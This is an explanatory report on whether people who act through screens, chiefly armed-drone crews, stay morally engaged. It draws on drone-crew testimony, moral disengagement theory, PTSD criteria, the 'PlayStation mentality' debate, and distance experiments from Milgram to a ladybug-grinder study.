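# Moral engagement when people act on the world through screens and remote interfaces

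## What it means to act through a screen and to stay morally engaged

People now fly aircraft, defuse bombs, operate on patients and kill other people while sitting at a screen. Whether they take in the harm as fully as someone standing next to it would is a question for psychology as much as for military ethics. Much of the evidence comes from the crews of armed drones.

Brandon Bryant belonged to one of those crews. According to Democracy Now! (2013), he served from 2007 to 2011 as a sensor operator in the US Air Force's Predator programme, running the camera while a pilot beside him flew the aircraft. HuffPost describes his workplace as a windowless container about the size of a trailer, with 14 monitors and four keyboards. He told Nicola Abé of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* about a strike he remembers in Afghanistan, more than 10,000 kilometres away. The Dish's *Remote Control Carnage*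 (2012) excerpts the beginning of the story, in which the crew saw a flat-roofed mud house and a shed for goats on the screen and received an order to fire. Bryant marked the roof with a laser and the pilot launched a missile, which needed 16 seconds to arrive. With seven seconds left, the ground was empty and Bryant could still have steered the missile away. Geographical Imaginations (2013) quotes the next part, in which a child walked around the corner, the screen flashed, and the child disappeared. Bryant asked the pilot whether they had just killed a kid, and the pilot guessed that they had. They typed the question into a chat window, and an observer they didn't know, in some command centre, replied, "No. That was a dog," according to Gizmodo's *This Conversation Between Two Drone Pilots Is Really Sad*.

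The story rests on Bryant's memory. According to WTKR's (2013) summary, he saw a small running figure that looked to him like a child. He was sure it was not a dog, and he says the report of the strike mentioned neither a child nor a dog. The return home after such a shift is better documented because it is routine. Crews often fly missions from home bases, and Duque points out in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* that they may take part in a lethal operation a few hours before they drive home to their families.

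Did the screen make that house less real to the two men who fired at it? Critics of drone warfare warned in 2010 of a "PlayStation mentality", but former crew members have answered that they saw more of the people they killed than most soldiers do. The same question applies to a human mind running on a computer, which would have no unmediated access to the physical world and would encounter anyone it helped or hurt there as data. Unlike Bryant, it could not leave the container at the end of a shift. He had also spent his life handling objects and meeting people in person before he ever worked there.

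Such a mind is called an emulation, or an upload. It is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which needs only to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but it would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation reproduces the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves like the original for the same reasons, which is why findings about living people could apply to it. No emulation of a human exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly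 16,000 cells. Even the "fruit fly upload" that spread on social media in March 2026, after a demonstration by the company Eon Systems, was a misunderstanding, as Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* explains. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, many neuroscientists think emulating a human brain is beyond current technology and computing power. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more hopeful, forecasting that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not in the next few years.

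### Mediated action and its channel

Mediated action means acting on the physical world through a technical link that carries sensor data to the actor and the actor's commands back. A surgeon at the console of an operating robot acts this way, and so does a technician who drives a bomb-disposal robot from behind a wall. Distance alone does not make an action mediated, since a gun crew that fires over a ridge may kill people 20 kilometres away without receiving any picture of them. Distance is not required either, since the surgeon may sit in the same room as the patient.

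The channel is the whole of that link, including what it shows, what it leaves out, its delay, and what it lets the actor do. Bryant's channel showed him the house and the shed from above but carried no voices from the ground. Two delays mattered: the time the picture took to travel halfway round the world, and the missile's 16-second flight. He could still change his mind during the first part of the flight. He could look, mark a roof or spoil the shot, but he couldn't knock on the door or shout to whoever was behind the corner.

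Remote channels vary a great deal, and a distant operator sometimes knows more about a target than someone much closer. Hot Air's *The casualties at the other end of the drone kill* (2022) excerpts an interview with Neal Scheuneman, a sensor operator who retired from the Air Force in 2019, in which he compared his work with that of a fighter crew. A fighter crew might see a target for 20 minutes. Scheuneman's crews watched one man for days, weeks or months, and saw him play with his children. "You are remote but also very much connected," he said. Any claim about what screens do to people therefore has to specify how sharp the picture is, how long the watching lasts, and whether the camera stays on the scene afterwards.

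### Noticing, feeling, judging, holding back

In this report, people are morally engaged when they notice that someone may be harmed, feel that it matters, judge whether the act is right, and let that judgment govern what they do. The last part is restraint, which includes calling off a strike, refusing an order, or simply not pressing the button. In ordinary life the four usually happen together. When you are driving and see a toddler step off the kerb, your stomach drops and you brake before you can describe any of it.

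A person can also feel strong concern for others and still misread what is happening on the screen. Imagine a sensor operator who is watching over a patrol under fire. She is frightened for the soldiers, and a man is walking towards them with a length of pipe on his shoulder. She takes it for a rocket launcher and reports it, and the man dies. She was concerned for other people, and her fear for them may have contributed to her mistake.

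In November 2015, in the Iraqi city of Ramadi, American forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State fighting position and struck the building. A military review later found that the object was a child. The case comes from a Pentagon archive that The New York Times obtained, which contains the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. However conscientious the watchers were, they had no occasion to feel or judge anything about a child, because they had not noticed that there was one.

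Restraint can fail even when the other parts of moral engagement work. In his essay *A Sensor, Darkly*, published in The New Inquiry, Bryant describes the first time he killed anyone. On his first mission, he had watched a roadside bomb hit an American convoy, and he felt like a total failure, angry and wanting vengeance. When a supervisor told him that he was going to shoot, he "put up a half-hearted objection". He wasn't sure that he could do it, he writes, "but I did it anyway". He had noticed what the order meant and felt a moral objection to it, but that didn't stop him. His feelings were also divided, since grief for the dead Americans was part of what pushed him to shoot.

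Most studies address only one of the four parts of moral engagement: noticing, judging, feeling or restraint. A questionnaire about guilt measures feeling, usually long after the event, and a crew can score high on it even if it misread the scene. An experiment on whether people will obey an order to hurt a stranger measures restraint, while one that asks volunteers to read about a dilemma and say what they would think right measures judging. The official inquiry into a strike that went wrong is often the best source on noticing, though inquiries mostly cover disasters and seldom the strikes that a careful operator stopped. So when someone cites the distress of drone crews as proof that they stay engaged, the evidence shows only that the crews feel, not whether they see accurately or hold back in time.

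### Moral disengagement and psychological distance

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the name moral disengagement to the ways people switch off self-censure while doing harm. In his account most people have moral standards and would condemn themselves for breaking them, but self-condemnation does not start up automatically, and there are eight ways to keep it from starting:

- Moral justification: the harm serves a worthy end.
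- Euphemistic labelling: a mild or technical word replaces the plain one, as when killing becomes "neutralising".
- Advantageous comparison: the act looks small beside something worse.
- Displacement of responsibility: a superior ordered it.
- Diffusion of responsibility: so many people had a hand in it that nobody feels it as their own.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences: the person avoids finding out what happened, or plays it down.
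- Dehumanisation: the victim counts as less than a person.
- Attribution of blame: the victims brought it on themselves.

A screen has no obvious effect on the first or last of these. Its most direct effect is on whether people see the consequences, since a camera can be turned away from an aftermath more easily than a person standing in it can turn away. A drone crew's division of labour also makes it easier to diffuse responsibility. Bryant held the laser, the pilot pulled the trigger, and a third person in another building ruled on what had died. If the figure was a child, that ruling gave the two men a distorted account of the consequences, which they had every reason to accept, though Bryant didn't. A screen can also work against disengagement, as when a crew has to keep watching after the explosion. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues,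 2026) suggests that the interface may do both in turn, softening the first emotional impact and then intensifying the brooding that comes later. This would be hard to test without following the same crews for years.

Bandura's mechanisms concern what people do with a harm they could acknowledge, whereas psychological distance concerns how they perceive the harm in the first place. Psychological distance is how far away something feels in space, time, social relation or likelihood. It can differ from actual distance, as when a cousin abroad feels closer than the neighbour downstairs. According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about things that feel distant more abstractly, in terms of purposes, and about things that feel near in terms of details. For example, someone might think of next summer's holiday as a rest, but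 think about socks and chargers if the holiday is tomorrow. Applied to Bryant's house, the theory predicts that a person who felt distant from it would think of removing a threat, while a person who felt near would think of a mud roof with goats beside it and somebody coming round the corner.

The theory concerns felt distance, so it does not by itself predict that drone crews think abstractly. After months of watching a man with his children, a crew may feel very little distance from him. Duque, writing up a discussion of a 2023 research review on stress in these crews, concludes that remote warfare is physically distant but "not necessarily psychologically distant". Abstract thinking is also not necessarily morally worse. A person who attends to purposes may lose sight of the victim, or may hold more firmly to a principle against killing.

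### PTSD, moral injury and the rule on electronic media

Much of the argument about drone crews concerns how the work affects them afterwards, and people tend to confuse two terms when discussing it. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. The usual definition is in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the *DSM-5*. *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014), from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, reprints the criteria. A patient must have been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The patient must then have at least one symptom of re-experiencing, such as nightmares or flashbacks; at least one of avoidance; two or more negative changes in thinking and mood; and two or more signs of heightened arousal, such as jumpiness or broken sleep. These symptoms must last for more than a month and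 cause real distress or interfere with ordinary life.

Moral injury is lasting distress, chiefly guilt, shame or loss of trust, after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. It is not a separate psychiatric diagnosis. *Compromised Conscience* (Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on police officers, paramedics and firefighters, reports that researchers associate PTSD with threat and fear, whereas moral injury requires neither. A sensor operator in an air-conditioned container is in no danger, so moral injury looks like the better fit. But the two overlap, since the diagnostic manual lists guilt and shame among the mood symptoms of PTSD, and the review cites work in which morally injurious events predicted PTSD. A person can have either condition or both.

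Whether a drone operator can qualify for PTSD depends on whether watching counts as being there, and institutions have answered that inconsistently. According to Hot Air, the personnel file of one Captain Larson, who had flown hundreds of drone missions, listed "none" under "COMBAT SERVICE". The criteria in the diagnostic manual are broader. They cover four kinds of exposure: going through the event oneself; witnessing it "in person"; learning that it happened to a close relative or friend; and "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of such events (Criterion A4), such as when police officers repeatedly deal with the details of child abuse. Details that reach someone only through pictures, films, television or other electronic media do not count under Criterion A4 "unless this exposure is work related".

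Under A4, a sensor operator who sees a massacre on shift can qualify if the exposure was repeated or extreme, but a viewer who sees one on the evening news does not. The manual does not mention drone crews, and a clinician still has to decide what counts as extreme. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Entitlement Eligibility Guideline (EEG)* (2011), in the version reviewed in January 2025, shows that the 2022 revision keeps the rule. For Canadian pension claims, the department also lists killing or injuring a person among directly experienced traumatic events, which gives an operator who fired a second way to qualify.

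Some of the research literature omits the exception for work. Xue and colleagues, who work at Chinese military hospitals, describe Criterion A as requiring direct exposure and state in a table that remote killing often fails to meet it. Their description leaves out A4 and its note on work. They also name diagnostic exclusion as one possible reason for low PTSD counts among drone crews. The manual's wording doesn't justify excluding these crews as a group, but a clinician who knows only the shortened version could do so, and the resulting low count would look like evidence that the screen had protected them.

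## The "PlayStation mentality" warning of 2010 and the replies to it

The best-known warning about drone crews comes from Philip Alston's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). As special rapporteur, Alston was an independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council. The report covers targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a specific person who is not in its custody.

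In the section on drones, Alston wrote that operators sit thousands of miles from the battlefield and see and hear it only over a remote link, and that they might therefore develop "a 'Playstation' mentality to killing". He added that some operators have never faced the dangers of battle, and that states must train them to respect the laws of war and have safeguards to ensure they do.

That sentence is all he wrote about the mentality. He gave two reasons, the distance and the screen, and cited no study, interview or strike in support, although the paragraphs just before it, on surveillance and faulty intelligence, have footnotes. People who quote the sentence as a UN finding are overstating it, because it describes a possibility and does not report that any crew had such a mentality.

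Four paragraphs before the "PlayStation mentality" warning, he described a "greater concern" about the people who give the orders. Because drones let a state kill without risking its own forces, he expected policy makers and commanders to be tempted to interpret the legal limits on killing too loosely. He thought a missile fired from a drone was legally no different from one fired from a helicopter. He also accepted that a drone's cameras might spare some civilians, but only if the information behind the strike was right. On a mission to Afghanistan, he had found that even troops on the ground often misunderstood local practices or believed information they should have doubted, and a team on another continent might be even worse placed. A more conscientious crew would not solve this problem, because it could still kill the wrong person if it acted on a false tip.

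### Four claims inside the phrase

People who use the phrase "PlayStation mentality" may mean that operators feel less while they kill, that they are readier to kill, that they or their institutions take fewer precautions, or that they suffer less afterwards. Each of these can be true without the others. An experienced surgeon feels less at the first incision than a student, but is no readier to operate unnecessarily. Brandon Bryant felt a lot before his first strike and killed anyway. An air force can shorten its checks even if its crews object.

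The claims also need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operators feel less | Crews' reports and bodily responses during missions, compared with those of cockpit crews striking similar targets | Training and selection calm people too, with or without a screen |
| Operators are readier to kill | How often crews question, refuse or break off a strike under the same rules | Open refusal is rare in a disciplined force, and the crew may not make the decision |
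| Operators or institutions take fewer precautions | Watching time, warnings, cancelled strikes and civilian deaths for comparable targets | Drones fly different missions from other aircraft, and states keep the records secret |
| Operators suffer less afterwards | Clinical surveys that have comparison groups and follow crews for years | A low score can mean protection, numbness or unwillingness to talk |

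Alston's sentence about a "PlayStation mentality" is closest to the first two claims, and his greater concern falls under the third. He did not discuss how the work affects the crews.

### Grossman on distance

The psychological case for the warning is older than armed drones. Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, set it out in *On Killing* in 1995. According to *Killing for Their Country* (Engen, 2023), that book and its sequel earned Grossman a reputation in North American military and police circles as an expert on the human side of war.

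In a long passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, Grossman argues that most people strongly resist killing another human being, and that distance from the victim is one of the things that weaken this resistance. He writes that soldiers who met an enemy at close range often did not fire, and that fewer held back when they could throw a grenade or shoot from farther away. Among artillery and high-altitude bomber crews, refusals were "extraordinarily rare". He plots resistance as a curve that falls from hand-to-hand fighting through the bayonet, pistol and rifle to the bomber.

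Besides physical distance, Grossman gives great weight to whether the killer can see the victim's face. Executioners traditionally hood or blindfold the condemned, and he cites Israeli research in which kidnappers were more likely to kill hooded hostages. He also describes several kinds of emotional distance, such as contempt for another race or class. One of these is "mechanical distance", the unreality of killing through a television screen, a thermal sight or a sniper's scope, which lets the killer deny that the victim is human. Grossman compared it to a Nintendo game fifteen years before Alston warned of a "PlayStation mentality".

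The evidence for the curve is weaker than its reputation suggests. Grossman relies on the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only about one in five US infantrymen fired their weapons in the Second World War. Scholars have heavily criticised Marshall's methods and his figure, though some still accept his broader observation that soldiers are reluctant to kill. A gunner also differs from a man with a bayonet in ways other than distance. He works in a team, often with an officer beside him, and the enemy he shells cannot look back at him. Any of these differences could explain why gunners seldom refuse to fire.

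Drones also complicate the curve because they separate range from sight. A Reaper crew is further from its target than any bomber crew, which puts it at the far end, but it may see the person more clearly than a rifleman does. Grossman's idea of mechanical distance would resolve this, since it treats a picture on a screen as a poor substitute for seeing. The crews dispute that. Grossman supports the idea with examples and analogies, and also draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which varied how near the victim was.

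### Cummings on the moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, focused on the design of the machine. She used the term "moral buffer" for an interface or automated process that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do with it. She set out the idea in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (Cummings, 2004) and developed it in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). She treats the buffer as related to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinct from it, because the buffer is the equipment or procedure that makes disengagement easier.

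Part of her argument concerns missiles that a commander can fire from more than 1,000 miles away and redirect in flight, within minutes, to a new target. Older missiles took months to plan for and nobody could redirect them after launch, so planners had time to think about whom they would hit. Cummings feared that the new missiles would let people kill without adequately considering the consequences. One military planning tool had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, and she argued that a small design choice like this could make it easier to feel detached while planning deaths.

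The other part is about handing the decision to the computer. Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 participants followed a wrong automated instruction, although they could have checked it against other information that contradicted it. In another study, Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer error. An operator who both defers to a computer and holds it responsible may come to feel that the machine chose. Cummings's civilian example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation, but an overworked doctor could use its output to say that the computer had decided to end life support.

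The experimental evidence is stronger for the effects of handing decisions to a computer than for the effects of distance, which limits what her argument shows about the crews Alston had in mind. Bryant aimed the laser by hand, and no program told him that the house was a target. Her argument fits better when a computer proposes an action and a person has only a moment to object. For example, operators of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. She is more cautious about remote weapons, writing that greater distance is "likely" to weaken the sense of accountability.

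Her account also differs from Grossman's in that designers can do something about the problem she describes. In a flight simulation run by Skitka and colleagues, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors caused by trusting the automation. Longo (2026) makes a similar point in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* about the screens people use to supervise swarms of rescue drones. Software filters, merges and ranks the information before operators see it, so whoever designs the display also influences what they can notice and care about. If that is right, screens do not all have the same effect, and whether an operator becomes detached could depend on how the screen is designed.

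### What the crews answer

Many crew members reject the comparison with a game. Some say that during a mission they feel present in the aircraft, above the people they are watching. This counts against the idea that a physically remote scene must seem remote to the person watching it. But it does not show that crew members feel responsible, since gamers can also feel present in a game.

A stronger reply is that remote crews see their targets in detail and often for a long time. In *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, Sixta Rinehart (2026) draws on her interviews with Reaper pilots, sensor operators, chaplains and clinicians at several US Air Force bases. Like Neal Scheuneman's crews, the crews she describes may watch a person long enough to grow attached to him or his family before an order to strike arrives. After the strike, the pilot has to fly back so that the crew can assess the result,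 so they see the dead twice. She writes that the camera can show the scene as if from about ten feet away, with images of bodies that fighter pilots never see. On this argument, the remote crew is closer to the victim in the respect that Grossman himself thought important.

Peter Lee, a British academic and former Royal Air Force chaplain, reached a similar view from interviews with the RAF's Reaper crews, which he published in *Reaper Force* in 2018. He has called their position a "distance paradox" because they are further from their targets than earlier aircrews were, yet see more of the people they kill and of what the weapon does to them. Since these crews served in a different air force, the evidence for this pattern does not come only from a few disillusioned Americans.

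Interviews may understate how detached crews are. Someone who has spent years hearing that his job is a video game has good reason to insist that it isn't, and people who no longer feel anything about the work may not volunteer to discuss it. The US Air Force has also complicated the crews' case by using video game tournaments for recruitment.

Watching for long periods can also harden people. The same article describes desensitisation as a possible result of repeated exposure, alongside nightmares and guilt. It also reports slang such as "bug splat" for the newly dead and "squirter" for someone running from an explosion. These terms are clear examples of what Bandura called dehumanisation, but they don't show how common it is, and people in other grim jobs also joke about the dead. Sixta Rinehart cites the ethicist Adam Henschke, who counts numbness as a second type of moral injury, in addition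 to the distress the term usually refers to. If he is right, a crew member who reports no distress could be unharmed or badly damaged. She makes no claims about how often either happens. The testimony refutes the view that a screen always makes killing feel unreal, but it can't show what the typical operator feels.

Defenders of drones have a separate answer to the charge that operators are more willing to kill. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car is a bomb, and he may die if he waits. A drone crew is in no danger and can keep watching. On this view, the distance that weakens resistance to killing also removes fear, which is one of the main reasons people shoot too soon. The advantage shrinks when the crew is protecting troops under fire, because somebody's life depends on a quick decision and the crew can hear the troops' alarm over the radio.

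### Killing without personal risk

In *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013) and later work, Christian Enemark, a scholar of the ethics of war, drew a different conclusion from the operator's safety. Soldiers who kill can usually justify it by saying that the other man was trying to kill them. This may not be the official reason for the war, but it is the one that many of them feel. An operator in Nevada cannot say this about a man walking across a courtyard in Afghanistan, who cannot hurt him and probably does not know that he exists. The operator has to rely on the order, the law and the good that the death is supposed to do, and he has no other justification if he comes to doubt those.

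Enemark thinks killing without risk is morally troubling, and he disputes only the claim that drone operators suffer less. He argues that the safety that is supposed to protect them instead takes away something that helps other soldiers live with what they have done.

One objection is that risk-free killing is not new, since artillery crews and sailors who launch cruise missiles have often faced little danger from the people they hit. But they rarely watch those people die, so the comparison does not show what happens when someone has both a missile crew's safety and a close view. A better objection is that drone operators often fire to save troops on the ground, so the soldier's justification, "it was him or me", becomes "it was him or them". Sixta Rinehart notes that crews become familiar with the friendly forces they watch over, often without those forces knowing it.

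This argument could be tested. If Enemark is right, a strike that rescues a patrol should trouble crews less than the planned killing of one man at his home, even when the picture and the aftermath look the same. A survey that records only how many strikes a person took part in could not detect this difference. The result would show only how justified the killing feels to operators, who can feel fully justified and still be wrong.

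### Cheap strikes and the conduct of the state

The institutional reading of the warning is about governments and doesn't depend on a theory about crews. Christof Heyns, who succeeded Alston as special rapporteur, developed it in a 2013 report, which the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints in part. A government that sends soldiers abroad has to answer for the ones who die. Drones reduce or eliminate those deaths, so the government faces less resistance at home, and it can also withhold the details of a strike fairly easily. Heyns feared that states would use force more often, in drawn-out campaigns with no clear limits of time or place, and would try to weaken the legal standards that constrained them.

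The crew's feelings have little bearing on the decision to strike. According to the media accounts that Alston cites, the head of the CIA's clandestine service or his deputy generally gave final approval for the agency's strikes. A sensor operator's grief over every strike does not make the next one harder to order. An institution can also push its crews towards killing by rewarding them for it, as Ukraine does by giving drone units points for confirmed hits.

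Lower risk to its own soldiers does not have to make a state careless. In *Further Developing the 'Playstation Mentality'*, Graham Dumas, then a law student, takes Alston's phrase to mean that armed forces take fewer precautions when strikes carry less risk for them. This reading combines Alston's sentence about operators with his larger concern about commanders. Dumas then adds an argument that Alston did not make. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers have a duty to accept extra risk to spare civilians, which is a lot to ask. A commander with robots can send one ahead to warn residents or find out who is in a building without risking a soldier's life. Dumas suggests that armies with such machines might become legally bound to use them this way, under the treaty rule that requires precautions before an attack. Drones therefore make precautions easier as well as killing, but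 a government can still use them to carry out more strikes without taking more precautions.

This is also why counting civilian deaths per strike would not settle the institutional question. A state could take more care over each strike and still kill more civilians in total, because it launched strikes that it would never have risked pilots or soldiers for. A fair test would require knowing how often the state used force before and after it had drones, and what it would have done without them. In 2010, even the number of civilian deaths per strike could not be established. Alston noted reports of more than 120 strikes since the first credibly reported CIA drone killing in 2002, and estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan that ranged from about 20, according to anonymous US officials, to many hundreds. Those figures are consistent with anything from one civilian death in every six strikes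 to several in each.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Training might change an operator's attitude. A psychiatrist at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told Sixta Rinehart in January 2025 about presentations there on the psychology of killing and on just war theory. They are meant to prepare people for psychological problems and to explain why a strike occurs. They are optional, though units often ask for them. Such training doesn't address the other danger, that a government finds force too easy to use. Alston wanted states to address that by publishing the number of civilians they kill, the legal basis for each policy of targeted killing, and the safeguards they apply before a strike.

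## Experiments that put the victim out of reach

Part of Grossman's argument about distance comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University. Volunteers thought they were joining a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. The learner was secretly working for Milgram. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, rising in steps to 450 volts. No current reached the learner, but he acted as if it did, and an experimenter in the room told hesitant teachers to go on.

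### Milgram's four distances

Milgram varied how close the learner was to the teacher in the first four versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) confirms the counts below from his handwritten data sheets. Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, describes what teachers heard through the wall in the version without the learner's voice.

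| Version | What the teacher could perceive of the learner | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | He is in the next room. He pounds on the wall at 300 volts, and after 315 volts he stops pounding and answering. | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice | He is in the next room, but the teacher hears him protest and scream. | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | He sits close behind the teacher. | 16 of 40 (40%) |
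| Touch | The teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate. | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Obedience fell unevenly as the learner came closer. The number of teachers who went to the end dropped from 26 to 25 when they could hear screams, to 16 when the learner sat in the same room, and to 12 when they had to hold his hand down. The overall drop from 26 to 12 is too large to put down to chance, but the groups were small, so the drop from 25 to 16 is borderline on a standard significance test and the drop from 16 to 12 could easily be chance.

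The textbook table also lists a pilot version in which the teacher heard nothing from the next room, and everybody went to 450 volts. If the pilot was otherwise comparable, thumping on a wall made about a third of people stop, and adding screams had almost no further effect.

Several things besides distance changed between these versions. A teacher who shared a room with the learner could see him as well as hear him, and the learner could look back. In the touch version the act also changed, because the teacher had to use his own hand against the learner's. A drone crew can see a person but cannot hear or touch them, and the person cannot look back. None of Milgram's main versions had the teacher watch the learner through a window or on a screen, so the results do not cover the case most like a drone crew's.

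The experiments do show that people can feel strong distress at a distance and still not stop. In his first published report, on the version in which teachers could not hear the learner's voice, Milgram (1963) described teachers who sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some who laughed uncontrollably from nerves. Most of the teachers still went on to the last switch, much as Bryant objected to his first strike and then carried it out.

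### Orders, shared work and doubt

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, not counting pilots. Haslam and colleagues pooled the data from 21 of them. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent went to 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues coded each version on 14 properties, such as whether the experimenter was present or whether the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each property shifted the odds of obeying when the others stayed the same. Eight of the properties made a difference, including how close the learner was to the participant.

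This is less independent support than you might expect from 740 people, because in 18 of the 21 versions the learner was behind a wall but could be heard. The estimate for closeness therefore still depends on the other three versions, shown in the table above, which had 40 people each.

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the learner was in the next room as usual, but the experimenter let the teacher choose the strength of the shocks. One teacher in 40 went to 450 volts. The wall evidently made teachers less likely to resist an order, which is a narrower effect than making them cruel and depends on somebody giving the order.

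In another version, the participant only read out the word pairs while a second "teacher", who also worked for Milgram, gave the shocks. Of the 40 participants, 37 continued to the highest shock, although the learner was no farther away than before. Drone crews also divide the work, but Bryant's part was much closer to the act than reading out words.

The distance of the person giving the orders matters too. Across the four versions in which the experimenter left the room, 33 per cent of teachers gave the maximum shock, against 46 per cent in the rest. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland revisited the experiments and also concluded that people obey more when the experimenter is near and less when the learner is near, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). A remote operator may be far from both. She could find an order harder to refuse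 from someone standing beside her than from someone typing it in a chat window, even if she sees the same picture of the target.

Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, points out that Milgram did not assign people to the versions of his experiment at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four set phrases he was supposed to use on hesitant teachers, and he may have pressed some groups harder than others. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's classic experiments, argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience and that others then read too much into the result. This criticism applies mainly to the headline figure of 65 per cent and would affect the comparison between versions less. The critique also accepts that the experiments demonstrate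 the influence of the situation.

A more serious problem for the question of distance is that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. It is easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall than when you are holding his hand. If so, some of the people who obeyed at a distance didn't believe the learner was in pain, so their obedience doesn't show indifference to it. Haslam and colleagues could not measure belief, so nobody can say how much of the 35-point gap disbelief explains.

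Obedience was high in a recent experiment as well as in 1961. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shortened procedure that ends at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed all ten switches. The experiment did not vary the distance from the victim.

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) came closer to a drone crew's situation. The learner was replaced with a computer-generated woman in a virtual-reality room, and all 34 participants knew she was not real. Twenty-three saw and heard her behind a transparent partition. She grew more distressed with each shock and said she had never agreed to this. The other 11 met her briefly and then received only her answers, as text.

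Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks. In the group that could see her, 17 people did and six stopped early, three of them after 19 shocks. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that seeing her affected how people felt. Twelve of the 23 people who could see her said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group, and their skin conductance and heart rate suggested more stress. Two of those who could see her emphasized the correct answer when they read out the options, and later admitted they had been trying to help her.

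So a picture and a voice can affect people even when they know nobody is suffering. But the text-only learner never protested, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing her from the effect of hearing her object.

### The ladybug machine

Milgram's teachers were under pressure to continue. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues wanted to know whether distance makes killing easier without such pressure. They needed a victim that people would hesitate to kill but that could plausibly die in a laboratory, so they chose ladybugs, which people like.

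Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the study, published in 2017. The researchers showed 317 students a black box with a conveyor belt that supposedly carried ladybugs into a grinder. They gave each student ten ladybugs in clear capsules and told the students to kill at least two, to test the machine properly, and as many more as they liked. The grinder was fake and no insects died. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others ran it from a different room and saw and heard it over a video link. Half of this second group believed the machine was on the other side of the country.

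Students in the same room killed fewer ladybugs than students on the video link. Among those on the link, believing that the machine was in another state made no significant difference. Both video groups had the same picture and sound, so this fits the idea that the video link matters more than physical distance, although the study could have missed a small effect of distance. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the university's announcement, adds that students who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions. Rutchick was surprised that the supposed location mattered so little.

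The laboratory's second study, *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), dropped the condition that supposedly involved another state and compared only being in the same room with using the video link. The researchers recruited 219 students. Two withdrew when they heard what the task was, and two more after they had seen the machine. The researchers excluded another ten who had not believed that the insects were dying, which left 205 for the analysis, 100 in the room and 105 on the link. After the task the students rated, on nine-point scales, how troubled they had been, how upset they had been and how much they had enjoyed it. The researchers reversed the enjoyment rating and combined all three into a score for negative emotion.

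| | Same room | Video link | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | 0.18, not significant |
| Negative emotion | 5.91 | 5.06 | 0.42 |
| Feeling of distance from insects and machine | 4.17 | 5.12 | 0.59 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. The groups differed by 0.85 points in negative emotion, and the standard deviation was about 2 points, so *d* was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who had been in the room with the machine would report worse feelings than a randomly chosen student on the video link about 62% of the time. This is a modest difference, since 50% would mean that being in the room had no effect.

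The result for killing is inconclusive and does not show that distance had no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* runs from −0.09 to 0.46, which corresponds to anything from slightly fewer insects killed per student at a distance to about one and a half more. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.40. If the true effect is 0.18, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

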